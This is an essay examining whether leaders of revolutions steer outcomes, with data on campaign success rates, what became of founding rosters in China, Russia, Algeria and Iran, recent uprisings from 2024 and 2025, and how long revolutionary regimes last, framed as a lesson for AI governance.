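# Do leaders steer outcomes? Evidence from revolutions and institutional change, and its use in AI governance

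## What would count as a leader steering a revolution?

Historians and social scientists have long disagreed about how far individual leaders determine the course of large political changes. Many people who work on AI governance expect the few people who lead at a decisive moment to shape what follows, so they put great weight on who will run the leading laboratories and governments as the technology matures. We can check that expectation against the history of revolutions, because in a revolution the old rules stop binding, a fairly small group takes over a state, and its members have often announced beforehand what they mean to do with it.

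*Social change and leadership*, a 2017 blog essay, makes the sceptical case that big outcomes such as the growth of Chicago or the collapse of the Soviet Union came out of many people's separate strategies, without anyone designing them. The essay allows for exceptions, such as Mussolini, without whom it says Italy's history would have been very different, and it accepts that leaders have some power to nudge events. To decide whether revolutions are among the exceptions, we need to know what a leader would have to achieve to count as successful.

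### Five meanings of success

All revolutions have two goals, as the political scientist Mark Beissinger (2023), in *The Evolving Study of Revolution*, observes: to gain power, and to change something with it afterwards. Scholars have written far more about how revolutions start and win than about what they lead to. For judging leaders, even two goals are too few. "Success" can mean any of these:

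- The movement wins power. The old government falls and the revolutionaries take over the state.
- The planner keeps power. The person who organised the effort still rules some years later.
- The regime lasts. The ruling group and the rules by which it holds power survive, perhaps under somebody else.
- The revolution meets its stated goals.
- The leader caused the result. With a different person in the same place, things would probably have come out differently.

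In an invented country, a lawyer named Maro spends ten years building a secret party against the king, promising land to tenant farmers and free elections to everybody. After a lost war, the king's unpaid army goes home, crowds fill the capital, and the party takes power with Maro as president. Three years later, his defence minister forces him into exile. The party rules for another forty years. It hands out the land in its first decade and never holds an election.

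Maro won power and lost it, and his regime outlasted him by decades. He got half of what he had promised. Suppose that two rival parties had promised the same land reform, and that tenants had begun seizing estates before the king fell. The tenants would then probably have got their land without him. Maro never wanted the one-party state, but he may well have caused it, since none of his rivals had a disciplined party with which to build one.

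So Maro changed his country a great deal but steered very little of that change. Steering here means bringing about an outcome that the leader intended and that probably would not have happened otherwise. Because both conditions must hold, steering is much harder to show than victory or long rule.

### Which revolutions to count

Revolution here means the overthrow of a government by mass mobilisation from below, with the aim of changing the political or social order. This excludes palace coups and failed uprisings, though failed attempts must be counted when asking how often revolutionaries win. A social revolution also breaks the old state and forcibly remakes property, class or culture. The sociologist Colin Beck, in *Revolutions Against the State*, considers Theda Skocpol's 1979 definition of social revolution the most influential in the field. It covers the cases most readers think of,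 such as France in 1789 and Russia in 1917. Beissinger put social revolutions at less than a quarter of all revolutionary episodes in an interview with Ferenc Laczó, *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time*. A planner is someone who organised or led the revolutionary effort before it won, not someone who joined or took over later.

The definition of revolution requires an aim but not a particular result, though some scholars require both. In *A Concise History of Revolution*, the political scientist Mehran Kamrava reserves the word for fundamental changes to the state, to its relations with society and to political culture. Among the Arab uprisings of 2011, he therefore counts only Tunisia's as a revolution, because a coup restored the old pattern in Egypt, while Libya, Syria and Yemen fell into civil war. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it can't be used to measure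 how often revolutions transform societies, because it excludes those that didn't.

More usefully, Kamrava distinguishes planned revolutions from those that began without planners. Every revolution, he argues, needs a weakened state, leaders and a mobilised population, and the types differ in the order in which these appear. In a planned revolution the leaders come first. A few dedicated people form a secret cell, which grows into a party or guerrilla organisation. The organisation fights the government's forces, usually from the countryside where the state is weak, and mobilises most of the population only after it has won. Kamrava's main examples are Russia in October 1917, China, Vietnam and Cuba. In a spontaneous revolution the state weakens first. Protests then grow, and leaders emerge from them, as in France in 1789 or Iran in 1978. He adds negotiated revolutions, such as South Africa's,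 in which the opposition can defy the state but cannot overthrow it, so both sides bargain.

Who ends up ruling depends greatly on whether the revolution was planned or spontaneous. In *From Rebellion to Revolution*, his chapter on planned revolutions, Kamrava writes that the head of the revolutionary party becomes the head of the country if the revolution succeeds. He writes that the first leaders of spontaneous revolutions seldom end up in power, because power goes to whoever has access to institutions. If we count only successful planned revolutions, we will therefore find planners in power almost by definition. Counting everyone who led the early crowds will instead show that few leaders gained power, but many of those people planned nothing.

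Kamrava presents planned and spontaneous revolutions as ideal types and says that most real cases mix them. Russia in 1917 had a largely spontaneous revolution in February and a planned one in October, so whether Lenin planned "the Russian Revolution" depends on which one the term refers to. Hindsight can also bias the classification. A party that plotted for twenty years and won gets credit for planning the revolution, but one that plotted just as hard and lost to a rival in the confusion is overlooked, and the revolution seems spontaneous. A fair test of planning has to start from the people who made plans, including those who failed, such as Che Guevara in Bolivia.

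### Who or what causes a revolution

The oldest version of the argument for leaders comes from the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle, who said in his 1840 lectures on heroes that the history of the world is essentially the history of its great men. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer replied in the 1870s that society must first produce the great man who changes it, and that the conditions that produced him explain most of what he then does. Spencer's argument is a better reason to explain where leaders come from than to deny their influence, since a person shaped by ordinary causes can still make a decision that another person in his place would not have made. The Montreal Review's *The Paradox of Understanding Revolution* describes the puzzle that remains: revolutions seem to run almost mechanically once the conditions exist, yet they do not start without people working to start them.

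Skocpol's 1976 article *France, Russia, China* gives a detailed account of how circumstances can produce a revolution. It compares those three social revolutions with countries that modernised without one, such as Japan and Germany, and with failed attempts, such as Russia's in 1905. All three old regimes were what she calls agrarian bureaucracies, in which a partly bureaucratic state and a landed upper class together controlled the peasantry. Competition from more modern countries pressed these states to raise more money for their armies, but landowners often blocked the necessary reforms to protect their own advantages. When the pressure grew too great, the administration and the army broke down. Peasants who had enough local independence to act together then revolted, and only at that point could organised revolutionaries have much effect. War mattered more than anyone's plan in this account.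 Skocpol thinks Russia might have industrialised along German lines if it could have stayed out of the First World War.

Three years later she summed up the view in the words of the American abolitionist Wendell Phillips: "revolutions are not made; they come." Her theory is less absolute than the slogan, because although Skocpol denies that leaders create the opening, she accepts that organised revolutionaries have great impact once the state has collapsed, "though not necessarily in the ways they originally envisaged." That is exactly Maro's position. Her argument weighs against the idea that a planner causes the victory, but it has much less bearing on what a leader can do with a captured state.

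Critics have disputed Skocpol's theory even as an account of victory. Kamrava objected in *Revolution Revisited* (1999) that it does not fit movements that began with a deliberate plan and a worked-out ideology, and named China, Cuba and Vietnam. China is a particular problem for Skocpol because it is one of her three cases. *Skocpol on the Chinese Revolution* (2014) draws on more detailed histories written since her book and finds that the Chinese process could have ended in several ways, so the conditions she lists were not enough to produce the revolution that took place. This finding allows for the possibility that leaders determined the outcome but does not prove it, since luck or foreign armies could also have done so.

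The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, started from the fact that major revolutions have repeatedly surprised everybody. People who come to dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. This makes the government look more widely supported than it is, and a slight growth in the visible opposition can then bring it down.

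In an invented example, ten citizens all dislike the government. One will protest alone, two will join once they see two others protesting, and the remaining seven need to see three, four, five and so on up to nine, respectively. The first citizen protests and nobody follows, because everyone else needs to see at least two protesters. If one of the two who were waiting for two others becomes slightly braver and needs to see only one, that citizen joins. The second protester brings out a third, the third brings out a fourth, and so on until all ten are protesting. The change in one person's courage was tiny and invisible, and all ten would have professed loyalty if polled beforehand.

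By Kuran's argument, a single protester can tip a whole country into revolution. But the protester cannot know this in advance, and influence that nobody could foresee is poor evidence of steering. Kuran told the magazine Persuasion that a few weeks before the revolution of February 1917, Lenin was telling an audience that he would never see the great revolution. Kuran's argument also gives us reason to distrust hindsight. Once a revolution has happened, the hidden grievances come out, an event that looked unlikely the month before starts to look inevitable, and the winners' memoirs will credit either history or the party.

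Beissinger takes a position between Skocpol and Kuran. In the interview with Laczó, he compares Skocpol's revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds until one trigger or another releases it, and Kuran's to wildfires that a single spark can start. He objects to Skocpol's view because many countries have had both the right conditions and plenty of triggers but no revolution, and to Kuran's because revolutions mostly occur where one would expect them. He compares revolutions to hurricanes instead. Warm oceans make hurricanes possible in certain places, but by his figures fewer than one in a hundred tropical disturbances becomes a hurricane, and much depends on interactions along the way. Similarly, social conditions set the chance of a revolution, and what governments and oppositions do to each other determines whether it happens.

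This theory is the most usable one for the question of leadership because it treats influence as a difference in odds. Suppose that conditions give an opposition a 30 per cent chance of winning under an ordinary leader and 50 per cent under an exceptional one. The exceptional leader matters a good deal but still loses half the time, and no single victory or defeat could reveal the difference. This makes the theory hard to refute from any one case, and the many comparable cases needed to test it are scarce. Kamrava, for example, thinks that leaders' convictions helped to shape the institutions that followed, and points out that Nelson Mandela believed in democracy while Lenin, Mao and Castro did not. He may be right, but Mandela, unlike the other three, also had to bargain with a state that was still standing, so the contrast partly reflects their different situations. Even when nobody forced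 a result, it may not be anyone's design, since some institutions may spread simply because they survive.

### Two traps in counting

Counting cases is most likely to mislead when the famous ones are treated as representative. Beck (2018), in *The Structure of Comparison in the Study of Revolution*, collected 148 comparative studies published in English between 1970 and 2009. They contained 639 case studies of 203 events, and twelve of those events made up 39 per cent of the case studies. Nicaragua's revolution of 1979 appeared 39 times, Cuba's 31 and Russia's 30.

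Beck then set the European cases since 1789 against a catalogue by the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who had listed 113 revolutionary situations in the same regions and period. The comparative studies had looked at 24 of them, or 21 per cent, and the mix was skewed:

| Share of cases | Comparative studies | Tilly's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Social revolutions | 26% | 6% |
| Failed or continuing contention | 33% | 54% |

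Beck concedes that Tilly's list is not definitive either, since there is no agreed register of revolutions. Still, scholars have clearly over-studied the upheavals that changed most and under-studied those that came to nothing. In a 2017 companion article, *The Comparative Method in Practice*, Beck found that only 65 of the 148 studies stated how they had picked their cases, and 15 of those gave historical importance as a reason.

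Importance is a particularly bad reason for choosing which leaders to study, because most of them became important by winning. The political scientist Barbara Geddes described the general problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Researchers who want to understand revolutions usually study places that had one. If a hundred planners each launch a revolution, ten win, and eight of those ten are still in power a decade later, the success rate is 80 per cent among the winners but 8 per cent among all the planners. Someone deciding how much to expect from a plan needs the smaller number. Beissinger's dataset of 345 revolutionary episodes partly corrects this problem by including uprisings that failed as well as those that succeeded.

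The other problem is that some revolutionary regimes still exist, so nobody knows how long they will last. The Chinese regime founded in 1949, for example, has lasted 77 years so far. Statisticians call such cases censored. Leaving them out makes revolutionary regimes look shorter-lived than they are, because the average then includes only regimes that have ended. Treating their current age as their final age also underestimates how long revolutionary regimes last.

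In an invented example of four regimes, one fell after 5 years, one fell after 20, and two are still standing at ages 8 and 60. The two that fell lasted 12.5 years on average, but that figure leaves out the two still standing. A better method includes them by calculating, at each age when a regime fell, the share of regimes still under observation that survived. At 5 years, three of four survived. At 20 years, one of two survived, because the eight-year-old regime has not reached that age and is no longer counted. Multiplying three quarters by one half gives an estimated 37.5 per cent chance of lasting beyond 20 years.

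Verdicts on goals and on people need the same care. In 2019 Kamrava judged that Tunisia's transition had been revolutionary "for the time being at least", and the qualification proved wise when President Kais Saied suspended the parliament in July 2021. Similarly, if the test is keeping power for ten years, a planner in the third year of rule has neither passed nor failed it. To count how many planners kept power, a researcher has to set the number of years first, then leave out anyone who took power more recently than that.

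## How often do the people who plan a revolution still hold power years later?

More attempts to overthrow a government fail than succeed. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counted 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a country's leadership or to win independence for a territory. Of these, 303 were armed and 325 relied mostly on protests, strikes and other unarmed methods. Chenoweth counts a campaign as a success if it brought down the government or won independence within a year of its peak. The 565 campaigns that had ended turned out like this:

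| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Armed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Both nonviolent and armed campaigns now succeed less often. Since 2010, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 per cent of armed ones have succeeded. Chenoweth suspects that governments have become better at handling protest, but puts more weight on changes in the movements, which have shrunk. The average nonviolent campaign drew 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak in the 1990s, compared with 1.3 per cent since 2010. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026), which uses a slightly different count, reports that 91 of 199 nonviolent campaigns from 1990 to 2020 succeeded, or 46 per cent.

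Scholars dispute whether unarmed campaigns work better than armed ones. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the cross-national evidence and found no clear basis for saying that unarmed campaigns are substantially more effective. Their objection concerns the comparison between methods, so it matters more for choosing tactics than for estimating how often challengers win overall.

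A group at HSE University in Moscow has built a separate database of revolutionary events since 2000. It includes attempts to force out a government by irregular means that drew at least 1,000 people, along with some borderline cases. Ustyuzhanin, Semichev and colleagues report on 222 events from 2000 to 2024 in *New Opportunities for the Analysis of Revolutions* (2026), an article published in Russian. About 40 per cent achieved their main goals and overthrew the government, roughly the same share as in Chenoweth's data, and another 10 per cent won concessions. As in Chenoweth's data, the share of full successes has fallen in recent years. Ustyuzhanin, Semichev and Korotayev had earlier argued in *New Opportunities for Analyzing Revolutions* (2025) that Chenoweth's data include too many successes, because failed attempts are harder to notice. If so, the true success rate over the whole century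 was lower than the table suggests.

Neither figure measures who held power afterwards. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues record whether the attempt succeeded at the time and leave later changes of regime to other researchers. They count Kyrgyzstan as a full success three times, in 2005, 2010 and 2020, because each time protesters drove out the president. The 2005 revolution therefore counts as a success even though Kurmanbek Bakiyev, the president it brought to power, fell in the 2010 revolution and went into exile.

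### The leaders who reached the top

The political scientist Jeff Colgan introduced a dataset of revolutionary governments and leaders from 1945 to 2004 in *Measuring Revolution* (2012). He counted a leader as revolutionary if the leader came to power through armed force, mass demonstrations or a similar uprising, and the new government then made radical changes in at least three of seven areas, which include the powers of the executive, the ownership of property and the relation between state and religion. Colgan found that revolutionary leaders were younger than other leaders and stayed in office longer.

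A revolutionary can outlast the typical leader without holding power for long. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009) lists the effective rulers of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, and half of them held office for 729 days (about two years) or less. About one in twenty lasted less than three weeks. The mean was just over four years because a minority stayed much longer, including the one in twenty who lasted more than sixteen years. These figures include prime ministers in unstable parliaments and presidents with fixed terms, so much of any revolutionary's advantage over the average may come from ruling as a dictator rather than as an elected politician.

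Colgan's second test also lengthens the average tenure he measured. A government needs time to change property law or rewrite the constitution, so a rebel who falls after a few months may never pass the test. Suppose ten rebels take power. Four fall after six months without changing much, and the other six make radical changes and last twelve years each. The average tenure is 12 years for those six but 7.4 years for all ten. Colgan's result therefore applies to leaders who held power long enough to do something radical, not to everyone who seizes it. His definition also includes officers who took power in a coup and then transformed the country, such as Muammar Gaddafi in Libya. They would not count under the narrower definition of revolution as mass mobilisation from below.

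In *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, Colgan and Jessica Weeks (2014) examined what kind of government such leaders built, mainly to explain why revolutionary states fight so many wars. They found that revolutions frequently end in a personalist dictatorship, in which no party, army or other institution can constrain the leader, and they argued that such revolutions entrench leaders who tolerate high risks. Part of the link between unconstrained rule and a firm hold on office may be circular, since a ruler who has outlasted every rival will look unconstrained to whoever classifies the regime. But the direction Colgan and Weeks propose is plausible, because a revolution breaks the courts, parties and officer corps that might have restrained a ruler, and the people who run the new ones often owe their positions to him.

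Another result from the Archigos data appears to conflict with the finding on how long revolutionary leaders stay in power. Goemans and colleagues found that a leader who came to power irregularly was more than three times as likely to lose it irregularly, by coup, revolt or assassination. Both findings can be true, because this one measures how leaders leave, not how long they stay. A dictator who rules for twenty years and then falls to a coup fits both. The Archigos figure also covers every irregular entry, and most people who seize power are officers replacing other officers. Potential rivals know that a revolutionary has usually defeated a whole regime, while these officers have removed only one ruler.

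All of this research tracks the leader who took power, who may have planned the revolution, joined it late or taken it over from somebody else. The leader's colleagues appear in the data only if they displace the leader. If twenty people plan a revolution and one of them shoots the other nineteen and rules for thirty years, the dataset shows one revolutionary leader with a long tenure.

### Four rosters

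To find out what became of the planners as a group, we have to follow everyone on a list of names from before the victory. The table does this for four revolutions. We date victory to the Bolshevik seizure of power in November 1917, the founding of the People's Republic of China in October 1949, Algeria's independence from France in July 1962 and the fall of the Shah's last government in February 1979. High office here means being head of state or government, a cabinet minister, a full member of the ruling party's central committee, or the head of parliament, the judiciary or a comparable national body. The counts show positions at the end of the tenth and twentieth calendar years after victory.

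| Roster | People | In high office after 10 years | After 20 years | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding congress of the Chinese Communist Party, July 1921 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 4 died before victory; 7 left the party or lost their membership before victory |
| Bolshevik Central Committee, August 1917 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 7 died by 1926; 11 died at the hands of Stalin's state; 2 lived on in lesser posts |
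| "Historic leaders" of Algeria's National Liberation Front (FLN), 1954 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 died in the war; 5 lost power struggles by 1965 |
| Iranian Revolutionary Council, before February 1979 | 14 | 2 | 2 | Assassins killed 4; 1 died naturally; 5 laymen left the leadership; 2 clerics moved to lesser posts |

These four famous victories were hand-picked and have well-documented lists, so they can illustrate how planners lose power but cannot establish how often it happens. Of the 57 people, ten held high office after ten years and six after twenty. If those shares were typical of winners, and if two attempts in five succeed, a member of a revolutionary leadership would at the outset have about a 7 per cent chance of holding high office ten years after victory.

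Of the thirteen men who attended the Chinese Communist Party's first congress in 1921, only Mao Zedong and Dong Biwu, who became a vice-president of the People's Republic, were still in the party's leadership when it won power in 1949. Both were still there in 1969. The other eleven had died or left before the victory, through attrition rather than purges. Wang Jinmei died of tuberculosis in 1925, and the party's enemies killed He Shuheng, Chen Tanqiu and Deng Enming. Zhang Guotao, who had been a serious rival to Mao, went over to the Nationalists in 1938. Chen Gongbo and Zhou Fohai left within a few years of the congress and later served in the Japanese-sponsored government in Nanjing. For this, the Nationalists shot Chen in 1946 and kept Zhou in prison until he died. The party's two most important founders, Chen Duxiu and Li Dazhao, are not among the thirteen because they did not attend.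 A warlord had Li executed in 1927, and the party expelled Chen Duxiu in 1929.

The party's leaders in 1945 were much more likely than its founders to hold office ten years after victory. In June 1945 the party's top body, the Secretariat, consisted of Mao, Zhu De, Liu Shaoqi, Zhou Enlai and Ren Bishi. Ren died in 1950, but the other four held high office at the end of 1959, and Mao, Zhou and Zhu still did at the end of 1969. Liu had become head of state before Mao turned on him in the Cultural Revolution, and he died in custody in November 1969. About one in six of the founders of 1921 held office ten years after victory, compared with four of the five members of the 1945 Secretariat. By 1945 the party had already gone through most of its splits and defeats, and these five men had emerged from them as its leaders.

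The Bolshevik list dates from about three months before victory, so nearly all the losses came afterwards. Lenin governed for a little over five years, until a stroke in March 1923 ended his political work. He died the following January. Six others on the Central Committee had died by the end of 1926, including Moisei Uritsky and Stepan Shaumyan, whom opponents killed in 1918. At the end of 1927, Stalin, Nikolai Bukharin, Alexei Rykov, Andrei Bubnov and Grigory Sokolnikov still held high office, but the party had just expelled Leon Trotsky, Grigory Zinoviev, Lev Kamenev and Ivar Smilga. Ten years later, only Stalin was still in high office. Of the 14 members alive at the end of 1927, ten were executed or died in prison, and a Soviet agent killed Trotsky in Mexico. Apart from Stalin, the survivors were Alexandra Kollontai, who spent these years as an ambassador, and Matvei Muranov, who had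 moved into minor posts.

In Algeria, three of the nine historic leaders died in the war against France, and nearly all the others lost power within three years of independence. Ahmed Ben Bella became the country's first president, and Mohamed Boudiaf, Hocine Aït Ahmed, Mohamed Khider and Belkacem Krim all went into opposition. In June 1965 the defence minister, Houari Boumédiène, who was not one of the nine, overthrew Ben Bella and kept him in detention for fourteen years. Khider was assassinated in Madrid in 1967 and Krim in Frankfurt in 1970. Only Rabah Bitat, who had also broken with Ben Bella, was back in office ten and twenty years after independence, as transport minister in 1972 and speaker of parliament in 1982. Counting at fixed dates misses Boudiaf's later return. The army brought him home from exile to head the state in January 1992, and one of his guards shot him dead that June.

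Iran's list is the least certain of the four. Ruhollah Khomeini set up the Revolutionary Council in January 1979 and kept its membership secret, and accounts differ on who joined when. The count uses the fourteen men whom historians usually place on it before the Shah's government fell. Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani held high office at both dates, Khamenei as Supreme Leader and Rafsanjani first as president and later as head of the Expediency Council, which settles disputes between state bodies. Another cleric, Abdolkarim Mousavi Ardebili, headed the judiciary until August 1989, so a count on the exact tenth anniversary would include three men. The laymen did badly at keeping power. Mehdi Bazargan, the first prime minister, resigned in November 1979, two days after students seized the American embassy, and his allies lost their influence with him. The list also omits Khomeini,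 the most successful planner of all, because he appointed the council but did not sit on it. He held supreme power until he died in June 1989.

### How the planners lose each other

Many revolutionary coalitions agree only on whom to remove. Beissinger calls these negative coalitions, and Iran's was one of the broadest. Bazargan's liberals wanted a constitutional government, the Marxist groups wanted a socialist one, and Khomeini's followers wanted clerics to rule. The groups could work together while the Shah was in power. After he fell, they had to write a constitution, and a draft that satisfied Khomeini could not satisfy the liberals or the left. Khomeini's followers, who controlled the mosques, the revolutionary courts and the new Revolutionary Guards, won.

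Something similar happened in Algeria, where the leaders had agreed on little besides independence and split into rival camps within weeks of achieving it. The guerrillas inside the country were exhausted after more than seven years of fighting the French, while Boumédiène commanded a well-equipped army that had spent much of the war across the border in Tunisia and Morocco. By then, having an intact army mattered more than having started the revolution. Boumédiène backed Ben Bella, and Boumédiène's troops marched into Algiers in September 1962.

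This problem is worse for movements without clear leaders. Chenoweth and Cebul argue that recent youth movements gain speed and resilience from organising loosely and online, but struggle to make binding promises in negotiations because no member can commit the others. Groups with recognised representatives are then more likely to shape what comes next. Ustyuzhanin, Zinkina and Korotayev (2026) examined cases from 1791 to 2019 in *Vanishing Vanguard* and concluded that the trend away from leadership is real, but older and smaller than people claim.

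When the movement does have commanders, the new ruler has to decide what to do with them. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, because an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. In an invented example, controlling the state is worth 100. The ruler's old comrade, now a general, would have a 40 per cent chance of succeeding in a coup and would get nothing if he failed. To keep him loyal, the ruler has to give him a share of power worth at least 40, which leaves the ruler with at most 60. If the ruler tries to arrest him instead, he has an 80 per cent chance of success but loses military strength worth 10, which leaves him with 70 on average. He therefore makes the arrest, even if the general never thought of rebelling. If the general's chance in a coup were only 20 per cent, the ruler could keep him loyal with a share worth 20 and keep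 80 himself, and both men would be better off working together.

In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* (2022), Anne Meng and Jack Paine studied African regimes, including those whose founders had won power by rebellion. They found that rulers of these rebel regimes were more likely than others to share power with military men, for instance by appointing a separate defence minister, and that their regimes seldom broke down. They argue that years of fighting together fuse the political and military leadership, so sharing power with a commander is less risky than it would be for a civilian who inherits somebody else's army. Fear of armed comrades is a reason to purge them, but a long shared war can reduce that fear. Mao's leadership, for example, held together for most of its first decade in power. He then dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, in 1959, after Peng had criticised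 the Great Leap Forward.

Ben Bella's case doesn't fit their account well. He shared power by making Boumédiène defence minister, and Boumédiène used the army he controlled in that post to remove him. The two had not fought side by side, since Ben Bella spent most of the war in a French prison.

Dictators usually fall in coups by insiders. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 per cent, in coups, while popular uprisings removed 32. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites the wider Archigos data, in which coups account for 246 of 374 irregular exits, or 66 per cent. Neither count is restricted to revolutionaries, but a revolutionary who becomes a dictator faces the same threat.

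Svolik's theory also explains why some founders avoid being removed by their allies. A dictator starts out sharing power with allies who could remove him if he took too much. He has an incentive to take more a little at a time, and his allies cannot see clearly what he is doing. If they act on every suspicion, they will start risky and unnecessary coups, but if they wait too long, he becomes too strong to remove. Each time he takes more power and survives, he becomes safer. Svolik therefore expects a new dictator either to fall fairly early or to become almost impossible for his allies to remove.

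By the spring of 1965, Ben Bella had been weakening Boumédiène's allies in the cabinet and was preparing to move against the foreign minister, Abdelaziz Bouteflika. Boumédiène saw the threat and overthrew Ben Bella first. Stalin, who kept power, divided his colleagues more patiently. He worked with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, and then with Bukharin and Rykov against all three. When he turned on Bukharin in 1928, Bukharin had already helped drive from the leadership the people who might have helped him resist.

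The danger of losing makes both sides quicker to strike. Goemans and colleagues found that only about one in five leaders whom domestic opponents removed irregularly escaped exile, prison or death in the following year. Unlike an American president, a revolutionary who loses power to his comrades usually cannot retire safely, so he has good reason to remove them first. The long tenures that Colgan found and the heavy losses in the rosters are therefore partly results of the same process, in which rulers keep power by removing their comrades. We cannot infer from this how long the regime will last. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, found that 71 per cent of authoritarian regimes born of violent social revolution survived at least thirty years, often well after most of their founders had gone.

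### The revolutions of 2024 and 2025

Recent revolutions offer a partial check, since nobody could have picked them for their famous leaders. The October 2026 release of the Moscow database, *Revolutionary and Quasi-revolutionary Episodes Dataset RAQED (2000-2025), V1.4*, covers 253 episodes, among them the youth uprisings in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar. By the spring of 2026 those three countries and Syria all had new rulers:

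| Country and date of overthrow | Who led the challenge | Who took power |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, August 2024 | Student coordinators | Muhammad Yunus, interim leader; then Tarique Rahman, prime minister from February 2026 |
| Syria, December 2024 | Armed groups under Ahmed al-Sharaa | Al-Sharaa, president from January 2025 |
| Nepal, September 2025 | Loosely organised young protesters | Sushila Karki, interim prime minister; then Balendra Shah, prime minister from March 2026 |
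| Madagascar, October 2025 | Young protesters, joined by an army unit | Colonel Michael Randrianirina, president from October 2025 |

Syria is the only case in which the person who led the effort became the ruler. Al-Sharaa founded the Syrian branch of al-Qaeda early in the civil war, broke with al-Qaeda in 2016 and went on to lead Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that ran much of Idlib province for years before its fighters took Damascus. When he formed a cabinet in March 2025, he gave the foreign, defence and interior ministries to men from the group. Kamrava's account of planned revolutions predicts this pattern, in which a disciplined armed party takes power and its head becomes head of the country.

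The overthrow of Bashar al-Assad looks much less like a success for its planners if the list of planners starts in 2011. Syria's uprising then consisted mainly of unarmed protests organised by local committees, and Chenoweth describes how Assad answered them with military force and chemical weapons. Over the next thirteen years, many of the early organisers died, went to prison or fled abroad. A movement that many of the survivors had feared achieved their original aim. As with the founders of the Chinese Communist Party in 1921, the course of a long war determined which planners were still present at the victory.

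In Bangladesh, the students at first demanded only an end to a quota system for government jobs. After security forces killed hundreds of people, they called for Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina to resign, and she fled to India on 5 August 2024. The students had enough influence to propose Muhammad Yunus, a Nobel laureate in his eighties, as interim leader, and several of them joined his government. Nahid Islam, the best known, left it in February 2025 to lead a new party. At the election a year later, that party won only a handful of seats. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party won a large majority. It had decades of experience, branches all over the country and a leader whose parents had both governed Bangladesh.

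Nepal's protesters had more say than most over who immediately replaced the leader they opposed. After Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned, activists debated candidates on the chat platform Discord and settled on Karki, a former chief justice. She governed only until the election of March 2026, as she had promised. The winner, Shah, was a rapper and the mayor of Kathmandu who ran as the candidate of a party founded in 2022. He had publicly supported the protests but had not organised them. His victory probably came closer to what the protesters wanted than Rahman's did, since many of them were angry at the old parties, which he defeated. A movement can therefore benefit from a revolution even when its organisers do not go on to govern.

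In September 2025, young people in Madagascar protested to demand reliable water and electricity. The uprising ended in what Ustyuzhanin and colleagues call a coupvolution, in which mass protest makes a military coup possible and the coup completes the overthrow. An elite army unit called CAPSAT joined the protesters in October, President Andry Rajoelina fled, and Randrianirina, one of the unit's officers, had himself sworn in within days. Chenoweth and Cebul thought it unclear whether the protesters would resist the new government if it ended the power cuts.

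These outcomes fit Kamrava's earlier claim that power in a spontaneous revolution goes to whoever has access to institutions. The fit is less impressive because "institutions" is such a broad word. It covers an old party in Bangladesh, a new one in Nepal and an army unit in Madagascar, and it would have been hard to predict which kind would win in each country. Nobody can judge before 2034 at the earliest whether the new rulers can last ten years. Randrianirina has particular reason to be wary of his own officers, because CAPSAT also helped Rajoelina take power in 2009.

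## How long do the governments that revolutions create last?

Dictatorships that emerge from social revolutions last much longer than other dictatorships. Governments that unarmed crowds bring to power are more vulnerable, and old regimes have overthrown many of them.

Levitsky and Way found that 71 per cent of social-revolutionary regimes survive at least thirty years, compared with 19 per cent of all other autocracies. They started from an existing list of 355 autocracies since 1900 and counted as social-revolutionary only those whose founders came from outside the state, took power irregularly and tried to transform society by force. This excludes Nasser's Egypt, where army officers led the changes from inside the state, and Uganda, where rebels won a war but left the social order alone.

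Levitsky and Way also searched the records of 219 autocratic leaders who held power for less than a year, in case some revolutionary governments had fallen too quickly to appear on their list. They found two, in Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, which brought their total to twenty.

### Recounting the thirty years

Levitsky and Way present their result as a survival curve, a graph with a regime's age along the bottom and the share of regimes still in power at that age up the side. The curve starts at 100 per cent and steps down each time a regime falls. A long flat stretch means that no regimes fell at those ages. With only twenty cases, we can check the thirty-year share by hand:

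| What happened | Regimes |
|---|---|
| Fell within months | Finland, Hungary |
| Fell after 4 to 25 years | Afghanistan, Bolivia, Cambodia, Guinea-Bissau, Nicaragua |
| Passed thirty years, then fell | Albania, Mexico, Russia, Yugoslavia |
| Passed thirty years, and in power when the list appeared in 2022 or reached thirty soon after | Algeria, Angola, China, Cuba, Eritrea, Iran, Mozambique, Rwanda, Vietnam |

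Thirteen of the twenty governments (65 per cent) lasted more than thirty years. Without Finland and Hungary, the share is thirteen of eighteen (72 per cent).

The published 71 per cent leaves out Finland and Hungary. The main analysis in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) includes only governments that were in power on 1 January of the year after they were founded, according to the article's supplement. Eighteen revolutionary governments qualified, and four of them fell within twelve years, which left 78 per cent. Guinea-Bissau's regime fell at the age of 25. The regimes in Eritrea and Rwanda are not counted at that age because the data stop in 2015, when both were in their early twenties. Eleven of the twelve regimes still under observation survived that age, and 78 per cent times eleven twelfths is 71 per cent. With Finland and Hungary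 included, the same method gives 64 per cent. The 1 January rule also removes short-lived governments from the comparison group, so it does not obviously favour the revolutionaries.

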